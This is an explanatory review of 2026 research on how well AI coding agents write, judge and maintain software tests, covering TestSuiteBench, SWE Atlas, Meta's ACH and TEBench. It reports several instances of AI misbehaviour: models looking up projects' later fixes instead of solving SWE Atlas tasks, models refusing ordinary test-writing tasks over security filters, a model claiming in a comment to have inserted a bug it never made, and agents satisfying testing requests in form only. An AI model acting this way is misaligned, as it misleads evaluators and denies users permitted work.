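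Showing the model the description and the code together raised detection by only about two percentage points over showing it the code alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or telling the model to check its own tests, did not close the gap either. Differences in coverage and in the number of tests could not explain the gap, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the quality of the assertions is the cause. On one set of exercises, even deliberately vague descriptions worked better alone than the full description with the code.

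Hamidi and colleagues gave the models inputs already known to trigger the faults, hid the code, and asked for assertions based on the description. Three quarters of the faults still went undetected, partly because it is hard to work out a correct result from a description. In suites selected for their mutation score, detection rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and the best detection rate was 28.6%. Suites selected for coverage did not improve, which is puzzling, since better assertions should have helped them too.

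Small models are especially unreliable at predicting the correct output. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models, with about 7 and 9 billion parameters, write inputs and expected outputs for programming-competition problems. On inputs where three accepted solutions agreed on the output, the smaller model's expected output matched theirs 28% of the time, and the larger model's 50%.

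Larger models did better in a small pilot based on plain-language business requirements. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, asked five models to write oracles for ten bugs in one Java library without seeing the code. DeepSeek-V3 did best, averaging 89% accuracy against the requirement and 86% against the actual program. Results varied greatly from bug to bug. Every model handled a time-zone rule perfectly, but none did well on a rule that chose a number's type by counting its digits.

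The researchers wrote each requirement after studying how developers had fixed the bug, so it already covered the behaviour that had gone wrong. Real requirements often omit such cases. For example, "orders of 50 or more ship free" specifies the shipping fee for an order of exactly 50, but with "large orders ship free" a model would have to guess it.

Many projects have no written requirements. For these, Zhao and colleagues had the model read the code and write a short description of what the method was meant to do. They then removed the code and had the model write tests from the description. The table gives averages across the models.

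| What the model received | Tests that enforced the bug | Tests that revealed the bug | Methods with at least one revealing test (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |

The description helped much more when the code was removed, which is consistent with the results from the Python exercises. But a description written from faulty code can repeat the fault, and in more than three quarters of the methods no test revealed the bug.

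### Can programmers spot a wrong assertion?

Tests that do not simply copy the code have a different problem: they can fail when the code is right. In the experiment by Bodicoat and colleagues, assertions written with the whole class in view failed on the faulty version in 71% of runs, as they should, but passed on the repaired version in only 58%. After each failure, someone has to decide whether to change the code or the test. Charoosaei and colleagues want tools to report such failures as possible faults instead of revising the test until it passes. They also want developers to check expected values against the specification before accepting a test.

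People may not be good at judging whether a test's assertions are correct. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged up to ten assertions that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written about short functions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

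The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would reject the right answer for some inputs. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Participants took 123 seconds on average when they found an error and 97 when they missed it. More experienced programmers were no more accurate. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. With incomplete explanations, participants judged less accurately than with exact ones and felt more confident than with no explanation.

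The experiment was harder than ordinary test review because its assertions were general conditions that every result of a function must meet, whereas many unit tests compare a single result with a single value. The researchers had also picked functions for which a model had produced a plausible wrong assertion. The experiment was easier in that participants could assume the function was correct. In ordinary review the code may be faulty, and a reviewer who compares it with a test that enforces the fault will find that they agree.

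In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through a specific example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. A reviewer can use the same technique on a fault-enforcing test by working out the expected result from the requirement before looking at the code. For example, the shop's owner could say what shipping should cost on an order of exactly 50 without reading the code.

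## How many faults does a complete AI-written test suite catch?

In October 2026, Egashira and colleagues used the TestSuiteBench benchmark to evaluate six coding agents. Each agent had to write a complete test suite for a program from a detailed specification, without seeing the code, so it could not copy the code's faults into its tests. Even the best agent's suites missed 44.5% of the planted faults, although nearly all of its tests were valid.

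All 165 programs are command-line tools, which a user runs by typing a command with options. They range from cmatrix, which animates falling characters on the screen, to the database SQLite. The median program has about 7,000 lines of code.

### From reference tests to specifications and mutants

Egashira and colleagues started with ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. Each of its 200 programs has a large test suite that checks only what the program visibly does. The researchers removed tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave inconsistent results, and dropped programs that lost too many tests. The remaining tests form the reference suites, with a median of 679 tests per program.

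The developers' documentation left out too much to write tests from, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in the company's coding agent Codex, read each reference suite and wrote a specification of every behaviour the suite checked. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

Agents then made the mutants by working backwards from individual tests. The researchers picked up to six reference tests for each section of the specification, and for each test an agent changed the program's source code so that only that test would fail. The researchers kept the three most narrowly focused mutants per section and had an agent narrow them further. They discarded any mutant that its intended test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests caught. The finished benchmark has an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking a single requirement, and 73% of the mutants fail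 exactly one reference test.

Vague wording in a specification could have lowered the scores unfairly. To prevent this, agents wrote a trial program and a trial test suite from each draft specification. Another agent judged whether each failure came from that work or from a gap or contradiction in the specification, and any fault in the specification was to be corrected. The researchers repeated the cycle until they attributed fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests to the specification. The share of valid tests rose considerably over these rounds, but the mutation score stayed low.

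In the evaluation, each agent had up to six hours per program, with no access to the internet or the source code. It was told that its suite would undergo mutation testing, and was asked to write tests that catch any mutant that violates the specification and accept any program that follows it.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program | Cost per test suite |
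|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The pass rates for the agents' own programs come from a separate task, in which the same agents wrote the program from the same specification. The results predate the flagship models of November 2026.

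GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid tests at almost the same rate, but their mutation scores differ by more than 12 percentage points. A developer who ran either suite on a correct program would see nearly every test pass and could easily conclude that the program was well tested.

### Why do valid tests miss so many faults?

Small test suites partly explain the missed faults. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests on average than the reference suites contain, and Egashira and colleagues found that suites with more tests tended to score higher across the benchmark. But Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites and still missed more than two fifths of the mutants. Many of its tests must have checked behaviour that no mutant broke, or checked the right behaviour in a way that didn't detect the mutant.

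Agents tended to score lower on longer specifications. The correlation between the number of sections and the mutation score was −0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol but only −0.16 for Opus 5, the best agent, so length explains little of what Opus 5 missed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose with more computation, from 31.3% at low reasoning effort, which cost $0.45 per program, to 46.5% at the highest setting tested, which cost $2.40. This is a gain of roughly six percentage points for each doubling of the cost, and the different models showed a similar pattern of diminishing returns. The main results use each model's default setting, so the other agents might also have scored higher with more reasoning effort.

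To check whether the agents had left out tests because they were unsure of the correct results, the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the specification and the correct program to run, without its source code. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A tester can run the correct program to find the right result for a chosen input, but must still decide which inputs to test.

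The agents mostly got the expected results right but tested too few of the situations in which the program could go wrong, so this weakness is separate from the oracle problem.

Combining test suites from different models catches only slightly more faults, because the models mostly overlook the same situations. With all programs pooled, Opus 5's suites alone killed 6,584 of the 12,130 mutants, or 54%. Adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the total to 7,134, or 59%. The remaining 41% survived all three models' suites.

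### Two files instead of one

One of the programs, ast-grep, searches source code for patterns. Its specification states that the `run` command accepts several files, but in one mutant the command ignores the second file. Opus 5 wrote a test that searches two files and checks for results from both, which catches the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, and its tests passed on the faulty program.

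The shop could have a similar fault if its free-shipping rule applied to the whole basket but the code counted only the first item. Tests with a single item priced at 80 or 20 would still pass. A test with two items at 30 each would expose the fault, because the basket should ship free but the code would charge 5.

Egashira and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, in which the agents test the main functions but leave out combinations of inputs and unusual cases. Another ast-grep mutant survived even Opus 5. It overlooks `await`, a keyword for code that waits for a result, but only in JavaScript and only when the user searches the current folder without naming a file. Opus 5 tested `await` in Python and a different pattern in JavaScript, but it named a file each time, so it never triggered the fault. A program with ten on-off options has 1,024 combinations, so a tester has to judge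 which are worth testing.

Sometimes the agents chose the right input but checked too little of the output. Many command-line tools can print a script that adds autocompletion to the user's shell, the program in which they type commands. One mutant printed the script for the Zsh shell when the user asked for the one for Elvish, another shell. Opus 5 requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

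### How hard are the mutants?

The researchers deliberately selected mutants that few reference tests catch, so Opus 5's score of 55.5% does not mean it would catch about half of all ordinary bugs. A fault that breaks a whole command, for example, would be much easier to find. By a rough calculation, even a reference suite with a random half of its tests deleted would score only around 60%. It would catch about half of the mutants that only one test detects and most of the others, and a typical suite would still contain some 340 tests. Opus 5 came close to that score without seeing the code.

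The choice of mutants can greatly change a mutation score. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built 2,636 faulty solutions from 800 programming tasks, using an agent to design faults that might fool a test suite. Seven models, all older than those in TestSuiteBench, detected an average of 39.8% of these faults, compared with 71.0% of mutants made by conventional methods. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 36.2% of the agent-designed faults. Mutation scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their mutants are similarly hard to detect.

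Selecting mutants that only one test detects could also produce faults that no sensible tester would look for. Egashira and colleagues give an example from hostctl, a program that manages lists of domains. Without further guidance, an agent made it fail only when the user added three domains with exactly the names in the reference test. The researchers therefore told agents to break the underlying logic. The new mutant keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names, so any test that adds several domains and checks the result can catch it. The researchers also removed mutants that failed only on specific values, but some faults may still be unrealistically narrow.

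The reference suites score 100% because the researchers discarded every mutant that the intended reference test missed. That figure doesn't show how well a skilled human tester would do with the same specification, and the benchmark has no human comparison. In fact, an agent wrote the original ProgramBench tests. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version of that benchmark, the agent could read the source code, the project's existing tests and its documentation. It also measured which lines its tests had run and used the result to guide further exploration. The agents in TestSuiteBench had only the specification.

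With access to the code, some of the same models compare well with people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, agents running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, wrote test suites that beat human-written ones on average, though on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were only about as good. That study used simpler mutants than TestSuiteBench, such as a flipped comparison or a changed number, and its agents could run their tests on the working program. Its results therefore do not show that agents would beat people on TestSuiteBench, but they are a reason to doubt that the low scores there mean agents test worse than typical programmers.

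The benchmark may also overstate how well agents test ordinary software, because its specifications are far more detailed than ordinary documentation. Egashira and colleagues examined this difference using 30 programs with extensive developer documentation. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked from that documentation instead of the benchmark's specification, it wrote 40% fewer tests and its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since no tester can check a requirement that is missing from the documentation. A team building new software would have to write down much more than most projects do before an agent could test it even moderately well.

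The validity rates could also be too high because TestSuiteBench checks each test against one correct program, but a specification usually permits several. For example, if the specification leaves the order of search results open, a test that requires alphabetical order passes on a reference program that happens to sort them that way but wrongly rejects a correct program that does not. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) addresses this by also running an agent's checks on other programs that satisfy the specification in different ways.

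TestSuiteBench includes only command-line programs in compiled languages such as Rust, Go and C++, so its tests do not cover the states and timing found in websites, phone apps and services that run continuously. The benchmark also gives every mutant the same weight, whether the fault would lose a user's data or spoil an animation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds that mutation scores are informative about real bugs mainly when developers can assume that the current code is correct.

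### Can agents build software they cannot verify?

Agents did better at writing programs than at writing tests, and Egashira and colleagues conclude from this gap that agents can build software they cannot verify. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed 92.7% of the reference tests, but its own tests caught only 50.1% of the mutants.

The two percentages measure different things. A program that gets most behaviour right passes most tests, but the mutation score counts only narrow faults that nearly all tests miss. An agent equally good at building and testing could therefore receive very different scores. A pass rate of 92.7% also doesn't mean the program is finished, since it would still fail about 50 of 679 reference tests.

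Some gap is also inherent in the work, because code can satisfy a requirement for every possible input, while each test checks it only for the inputs the tester chose. For example, a programmer who writes a loop over all the files a user names has handled any number of files without considering each case, but a tester has to think of trying two. Human programmers face the same asymmetry, and without a human comparison the benchmark cannot show whether the gap is larger for AI.

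The scores also come from faults planted in the reference programs, which are not necessarily the mistakes agents make in their own code. Handling several files might seem so obvious to an agent that it gets this right in its own code but forgets to test for it. The agent might also overlook the case in both tasks, which would be much worse. The mutation score is the same in either case.

Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that current agents, given only a specification, do not write test suites thorough enough to be the only check on a program. *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap in November 2026 using 100 tasks from 78 Python projects, each with several recorded defects. The agent had to work out from the requirements what to test and where to look, whereas many earlier benchmarks specify which issue to test or which files to inspect.

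Across seven frontier agents, 91.47% of the tests passed, and they covered 80.48% of the relevant changes. But the fail-to-pass rate was only 26.36%, so the tests usually ran the relevant code without exposing its faults.

In a second task, Zhang asked the agents to find the defects by running the code and analysing what happened. The agents identified 78.11% of the faulty files but only 51.29% of the faulty functions. Writing their own tests raised these shares by just 4.99 and 2.77 percentage points over using only the project's existing tests.

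The best evidence that agents can do some verification comes from hardware design, where engineers simulate a chip before production to check that it behaves as specified. *DVBench* (2026) asks agents to build a complete environment for such checks, including a model that predicts the correct behaviour. Codex with GPT-6 Astra detected an average of 85.79% of the mutants, which are versions of the design with deliberately inserted faults. It found all ten mutants in 55.79% of the tasks and missed at least one in the rest.

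DVBench and TestSuiteBench use different mutants, and the difference between 85.79% and 50.1% may reflect how hard those mutants are to catch. The working conditions also differ. An agent in DVBench can take up to 300 turns, and to succeed on a task it must also reach at least 90% on four measures of coverage. The researchers attribute part of the value of a written test plan to its structure. A list of features divides the specification into separate obligations, and for each one the plan specifies the conditions to create, the signals to observe and the rules for judging them.

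### Showing the model which faults its tests miss

Agents often stop before using the information available to them. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* examined 675 records of GPT-5.6 Sol writing tests in Codex. In 55.7% of them, the agent made no recorded attempt to measure coverage, so it had results showing that its tests passed but no data on which code they missed. In 15.3%, it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested. A prompt that warned the agent about these failures improved most measures on a sample of 41 projects but led to slightly more redundant tests.

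Just telling agents to use a better testing method seems to help less. In *agentic testing*, the programmer Luu reports that agents asked to use a particular technique tend to write their usual tests inside the new framework or apply the technique superficially. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits the agents' tendency to satisfy requests in form only.

More specific guidance about what the code must do can help. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that worked from contracts, statements of what the code must guarantee. Both produced a passing suite in more than 94% of first attempts, but according to the paper, the contracts improved branch coverage and the detection of historical bugs.

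Mutants can provide more direct feedback, and some agents in TestSuiteBench made their own without being told to. According to an automatic search of the logs by Egashira and colleagues, Opus 5 wrote a version of the program to test against for 149 of the 165 specifications and tried mutants for 33. This may have contributed to its lead. However, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only four such programs and no mutants, yet scored nine points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote 58 programs.

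*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes MutGen, a tool that repeatedly shows a model the mutants its tests have failed to kill. MutGen reached mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of Java exercises. These exercises are far simpler than complete programs, and MutGen's feedback gives it an advantage over an agent that must guess which requirements the mutants will break.

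This feedback is slow to use in training because every mutant has to be run after each new test. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the text alone whether a test would run, add coverage and kill more mutants. The model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.69. That may be good enough to filter candidate tests, but a developer would still have to run them to be sure. Bruches and colleagues also describe earlier work that trained two models against each other, one writing code and the other writing tests to catch its bugs. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

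*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool that Meta ran in late 2024 on 10,795 classes from seven of its platforms, including Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. ACH used Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from that year, and focused on faults that could violate users' privacy.

ACH starts with a description of a concern, such as a past privacy bug. The model writes a similar fault into existing code, and ACH keeps the altered code, called a mutant, only if it builds and passes all the current tests. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. If the model judges that it does, ACH prompts it to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Before an engineer sees the test, ACH runs it to confirm that it builds, passes consistently and catches a fault that the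 existing tests miss.

The model sometimes claimed in a comment that it had introduced a bug but changed nothing else. These comments could cause errors in the check for equivalent mutants, which initially recognised only 47% of such mutants. Once the researchers removed added comments and discarded identical copies, the combined procedure recognised 96%.

ACH produced 571 tests. Almost half of them, 277, added no line coverage to the existing tests, so a tool that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them. Foster and colleagues compared ACH with TestGen-LLM, an earlier Meta tool that aims to increase coverage. TestGen-LLM wrote tests for 32% of the classes and killed 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH wrote tests for 5.3% of the classes and killed 15% of the mutants. Targeting particular faults helped, although most of the mutants still survived.

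In December 2024, engineers from Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the tests as they would any proposed change to the code. They accepted 73% overall, with 90% accepted at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have different standards. The engineers judged 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, and accepted many of the others because they covered substantial code or a tricky special case.

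The acceptance rate measures how often engineers found the tests worth keeping, not how many real bugs the tests later prevented. ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code, so they can require faulty behavior that already exists but can't reveal it.

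## Can agents add and update tests in an existing codebase?

An agent that writes tests usually has to add them to a suite that people have built up over years. The new tests should cover what the suite lacks, and the agent also has to update old tests as the code changes. Agents became much better at adding tests during 2026, but evidence from that year suggests that they often overlook old tests that need changing.

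The clearest record of the improvement comes from the test-writing part of SWE Atlas, in which Scale Labs gives agents 90 tasks from 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Each prompt outlines, in plain language, an important behaviour that the project lacks tests for. The agent has to find the relevant code, decide which cases to test and put the tests in a sensible place. Of the tasks, 41 involve unit tests, 44 integration tests and 5 acceptance tests.

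### Three checks on the agent's tests

One task concerns paperless-ngx, a program for archiving documents that can export its whole collection to a folder. The prompt asks for five integration tests:

- Export everything, wipe the database, import the files again and check that all the documents are back.
- Export twice and check that the program skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed.
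- Do the same in a mode that compares checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.
- Delete a document and check what the next export does with the leftover file.
- Change a document's details so that its exported file has to move, and check that the old folder disappears.

The agent submits its tests with a list of their names, and a language model judges whether the list is accurate. Agents rarely fail this check.

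The grader then runs the listed tests twice. They must all pass on the working program and all fail after the grader removes the code for the behaviour they are meant to test. This removal check is a mutation test with one very crude mutant. A test that still passes without the export code probably has little to do with exporting.

Finally, a language model checks the tests against criteria that human experts wrote for the task. A task has 17 criteria on average, but only those about completeness are compulsory. In the export task, for example, the tests must verify that the import restores every document and that the old folder disappears after a file moves. Other criteria concern style and do not affect the score, such as using the project's existing helper function to run the export.

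An agent completes a task only if it passes all three checks. It could write five sound export tests and still fail because none of them checks for the old folder. The scores therefore understate how complete the tests typically are. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of ten required criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 60% of the time.

### Missing cases and surplus tests

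Scale Labs found that agents failed most often because they left out required cases. With both models on the same minimal scaffold, Opus 4.7 met the completeness criteria in about 62% of attempts, and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download, did so in 33%. According to Scale Labs, agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. Occasionally they misunderstood the code and tested a different situation from the one in the prompt.

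Writing more tests did not raise the scores. GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models on the minimal scaffold, wrote the fewest tests, and models that wrote many failed the removal check more often. Much of this is due to the benchmark's rules: an agent fails the whole task if it adds a correct test of neighbouring behaviour, because that test still passes after the grader removes the code. In TestSuiteBench, which doesn't penalise extra valid tests, larger suites tended to score higher.

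Some tests failed the removal check because of weak assertions. One task in paperless-ngx concerns `handle_mail_rule`, a function that applies a user's rule to the messages in a mailbox. In the broken version, the function does nothing and returns 0. GPT-5.4's test ran the function on two messages that the program had already seen, and expected it to return 0 and leave both in the mailbox. A function that does nothing meets both expectations, so the test passed on the broken version. The expert's solution used cases with a visible effect, such as a rule that deletes two of the three messages in a mailbox.

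GPT-5.4's test could still catch a version that processed old mail a second time. Tests of this kind earn no credit under the removal check, even though agents also lose marks for failing to test what a function should leave alone. A thorough tester would write both tests, or a single test that checks first that the function works and then that it leaves old messages untouched.

The style criteria show another weakness that matters to whoever maintains the tests. Opus 4.6 often created new files instead of adding to existing ones. In one project, it put its tests in `test_add_header.py`, named after the function, although related tests were already in `test_email_utils.py`. Opus 4.6 met the placement criteria 49% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4. Both companies' models scored about ten percentage points higher on placement in their own company's scaffold.

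### Scores during 2026

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 36.7% of the tasks. By November, Fable 5.1 had reached 67.0%. The table gives selected results from Scale Labs' leaderboard, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.7% ± 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 38.5% ± 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 49.6% ± 5.9 |
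| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% ± 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5* | Claude Code | 55.6% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | Claude Code | 67.0% ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.4% ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | Codex | 45.9% ± 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% ± 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 29.8% ± 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% ± 5.9 |

On 11 November 2026, the leaderboard had no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model.

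The rise is large enough to matter for forecasts of when AI will automate software work, but its exact size is uncertain because the measurement changed in several ways. Asterisks mark models that refused some tasks because the tasks set off their security filters. Scale Labs counted these refusals as failures, reasoning that a user would get nothing either. The scores therefore understate how well these models write tests when they don't refuse, which may explain why Fable 5 scored below Opus 5.

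Other models' scores may be too high. Scale Labs noticed that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to look up the projects' later fixes instead of working out the answer. The models downloaded the fixes from the internet, searched for them in the project's history or read them in the source code of installed packages. Scale Labs changed the dataset in July 2026 to prevent this, but the leaderboard does not mark which scores come from the old version.

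The evaluation conditions also changed. Scale Labs raised the limit on mini-SWE-agent, its minimal scaffold, from 250 to 500 steps for newer models, so they can explore the code for longer than older models could. The Claude entries from Opus 4.8 onwards used an extra-high reasoning setting, while those for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 list no setting. The scaffold can also affect scores, and a developer's own scaffold doesn't always improve its model's score. In Scale Labs' published results, GPT-5.4 did better in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent (44.4% against 40.0%), but Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent (38.5% against 43.3%).

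These changes probably don't account for the whole rise in the Claude models' scores. Opus 5 scored about 25 percentage points above Opus 4.6 in the same kind of scaffold, and neither has an asterisk. Scores on a subset of 30 tasks also rose with each release from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026. OpenAI's models improved less. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra is about six points, and their confidence intervals overlap.

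Agents can also be inconsistent, which an average score doesn't show. Scale Labs ran every task three times. Across all of SWE Atlas, which also includes questions about code and restructuring tasks, GPT-5.4 in Codex succeeded in 43.5% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. A developer who gets good tests from an agent once can't assume that the next request will go as well.

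### What agents add to real projects

In a benchmark, an agent is told to write tests, but in everyday work it often has to decide for itself whether a change needs any. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,254,878 commits, or saved sets of changes, made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with instruction files for coding agents. Agents wrote or co-wrote 48,563 of the commits. Of these, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits.

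Agents also used mocks, or stand-ins for real components, more often. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agent commits added a mock, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. Mocks make tests fast and predictable, but a test that uses one shows only that the code works with the stand-in. For example, if a test of the online shop's basket replaces the shipping function with a mock that always returns 5, the test will keep passing even if the real function starts returning 500.

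Agents and people differ less when they are compared within the same projects. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. In the 179 projects with 50 or more agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, which they class as a small effect.

The count is also the same for a commit with one mock as for a commit with fifty, and it includes both sensible and needless mocks. So agents probably add mocks somewhat more often than people do, but the numbers do not show that agents add too many.

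*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) is a more controlled comparison. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent. The researchers compared pull requests of similar size within each project, because projects differ greatly in how much they test.

This choice changed the result. Within a typical project, 55.0% of the pull requests with agent support changed test code, compared with 45.8% of the human ones. With all the projects pooled, the shares were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because developers used agents most in projects where people change tests less often.

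For every 100 pull requests of the same size, those with agent support included 7 to 10 more that added a test, but 5 to 8 fewer that changed an existing test and 1 to 4 fewer that deleted one. Agents may have neglected old tests that needed attention, or developers may have given them work that did not require changing old tests. We cannot tell which from these counts alone. However, among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the shortfall in test upkeep was largest in projects whose developers often revise their tests, as we would expect if agents were neglecting old tests.

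The tests that agents added looked much like those people write. They had about the same number of assertions, and 6.4% had no check of the result, compared with 10.6% of human-written tests. Milanese and colleagues also found no clear difference in mock use between individual agent and human tests of the same length, although their estimate is imprecise and leaves out mocks shared by a whole test class. This may be compatible with the findings of Hora and Robbes. If agents write more tests per commit, more of their commits will contain a mock even if each test is no more likely to use one.

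The one sign of weaker tests was in pull requests that changed only tests. In these, agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they ran, but this result comes from only 11 projects. The median project in the full sample has three contributors and three stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), so results may differ at large companies. People also reviewed the pull requests before accepting them and may have corrected the agents' tests.

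### Broken, stale and missing tests

A change to the code can affect its tests in three ways. Suppose the online shop raises its limit for free shipping from 50 to 60 and adds express delivery for 10.

- The test that expects free shipping on an order of 50 now fails. The change has **broken** it.
- Another test expects a fee of 5 on an order of 49, just below the old limit. It still passes, but it has gone **stale**, because an order of 49 no longer tests the edge of the rule. If a programmer typed 55 instead of 60, this test would not notice.
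- No test orders express delivery, so one is **missing**.

An agent could fix the broken test by changing the expected fee from 0 to 5. The whole suite would then pass, but no test would check the new limit of 60.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents find breaking, stale and missing tests. It contains 314 past changes to ten Java projects. The agent receives the project with the new code and the old tests, and has to decide which tests to change and where to add new ones. The researchers then compare its edits with the developers' edits. About 70% of the tasks involve more than one of the three kinds of problem.

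The table gives averages across the seven combinations of scaffold and model tested, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex. The F1 score falls when agents miss tests or make needless edits. The update score measures the quality of the edits by whether the tests run, which code they cover and how closely they resemble the developer's tests.

| Kind of test | Affected tests found | F1 score | Update score |
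|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 68% | 59.9% | 72.7% |
| Stale | 42% | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| Missing | 45% | 52.9% | 60.7% |

The 45% for missing tests is a lenient count, because a missing test counts as "found" if the agent added any test to the same file the developer did. Stale tests were the hardest to identify but not the hardest to fix. On tasks with only stale tests, the update score was 78.4%, close to the 84.2% on tasks with only broken ones. Once an agent finds a stale test, it often needs to change only an assertion.

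The choice of model made little difference, with overall F1 scores ranging from 45.7% to 49.4%. Agents also changed too much when the job was small, editing between three and four tests on average where the developer had edited one.

A simple program found 59% of the stale tests, more than any of the agents did, by flagging every test that used a changed class and called a changed function. Only 2% of the tests it flagged needed attention, so it was useless in practice. But its result shows that many of the stale tests had a visible connection to the change that an agent could have followed.

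### Why agents overlook tests that still pass

One task from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, shows how agents miss stale tests. The developer changed 12 lines of code to fix how the library indents its output. Three tests in different files failed because they expected the old layout. A fourth, `unwrap`, removed all line breaks from the output before checking it, so it passed whatever the layout. The developer rewrote `unwrap` to check the layout too, and added a test of indentation in three situations.

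Claude Code, Codex and the open-source scaffold OpenCode all fixed the three broken tests. None touched `unwrap`. Only Codex added a new test, and it covered one of the three situations.

The log of the Codex run shows why. The agent read the change, ran the most obvious test file and fixed the failure it found there. It found the other two failures only when it later ran the whole suite. Once it fixed those, every test passed and coverage was adequate, so it stopped. Shang and colleagues describe this as a loop of running tests, seeing a failure and fixing it, which misses stale tests because they never fail.

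The instructions did not cause the problem. They included a request to find outdated tests, a warning that passing was not enough and a suggestion to measure coverage. But coverage can't show that a test like `unwrap` is outdated, because the test still runs the changed code and only checks too little of the result. To find it, the agent would have to read a passing test and judge whether it still checks what it was written to check.

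Agents can also mistake the absence of an error for success. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which a project's instructions for Claude Code contained an outdated test command.

In 64 of 80 runs, at least one attempt to test the code ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these attempts as an error. The agent had shortened the output with a second command, and the system reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of the 40 runs with a Sonnet model, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests. The agents still fixed the bug, but needed extra steps.

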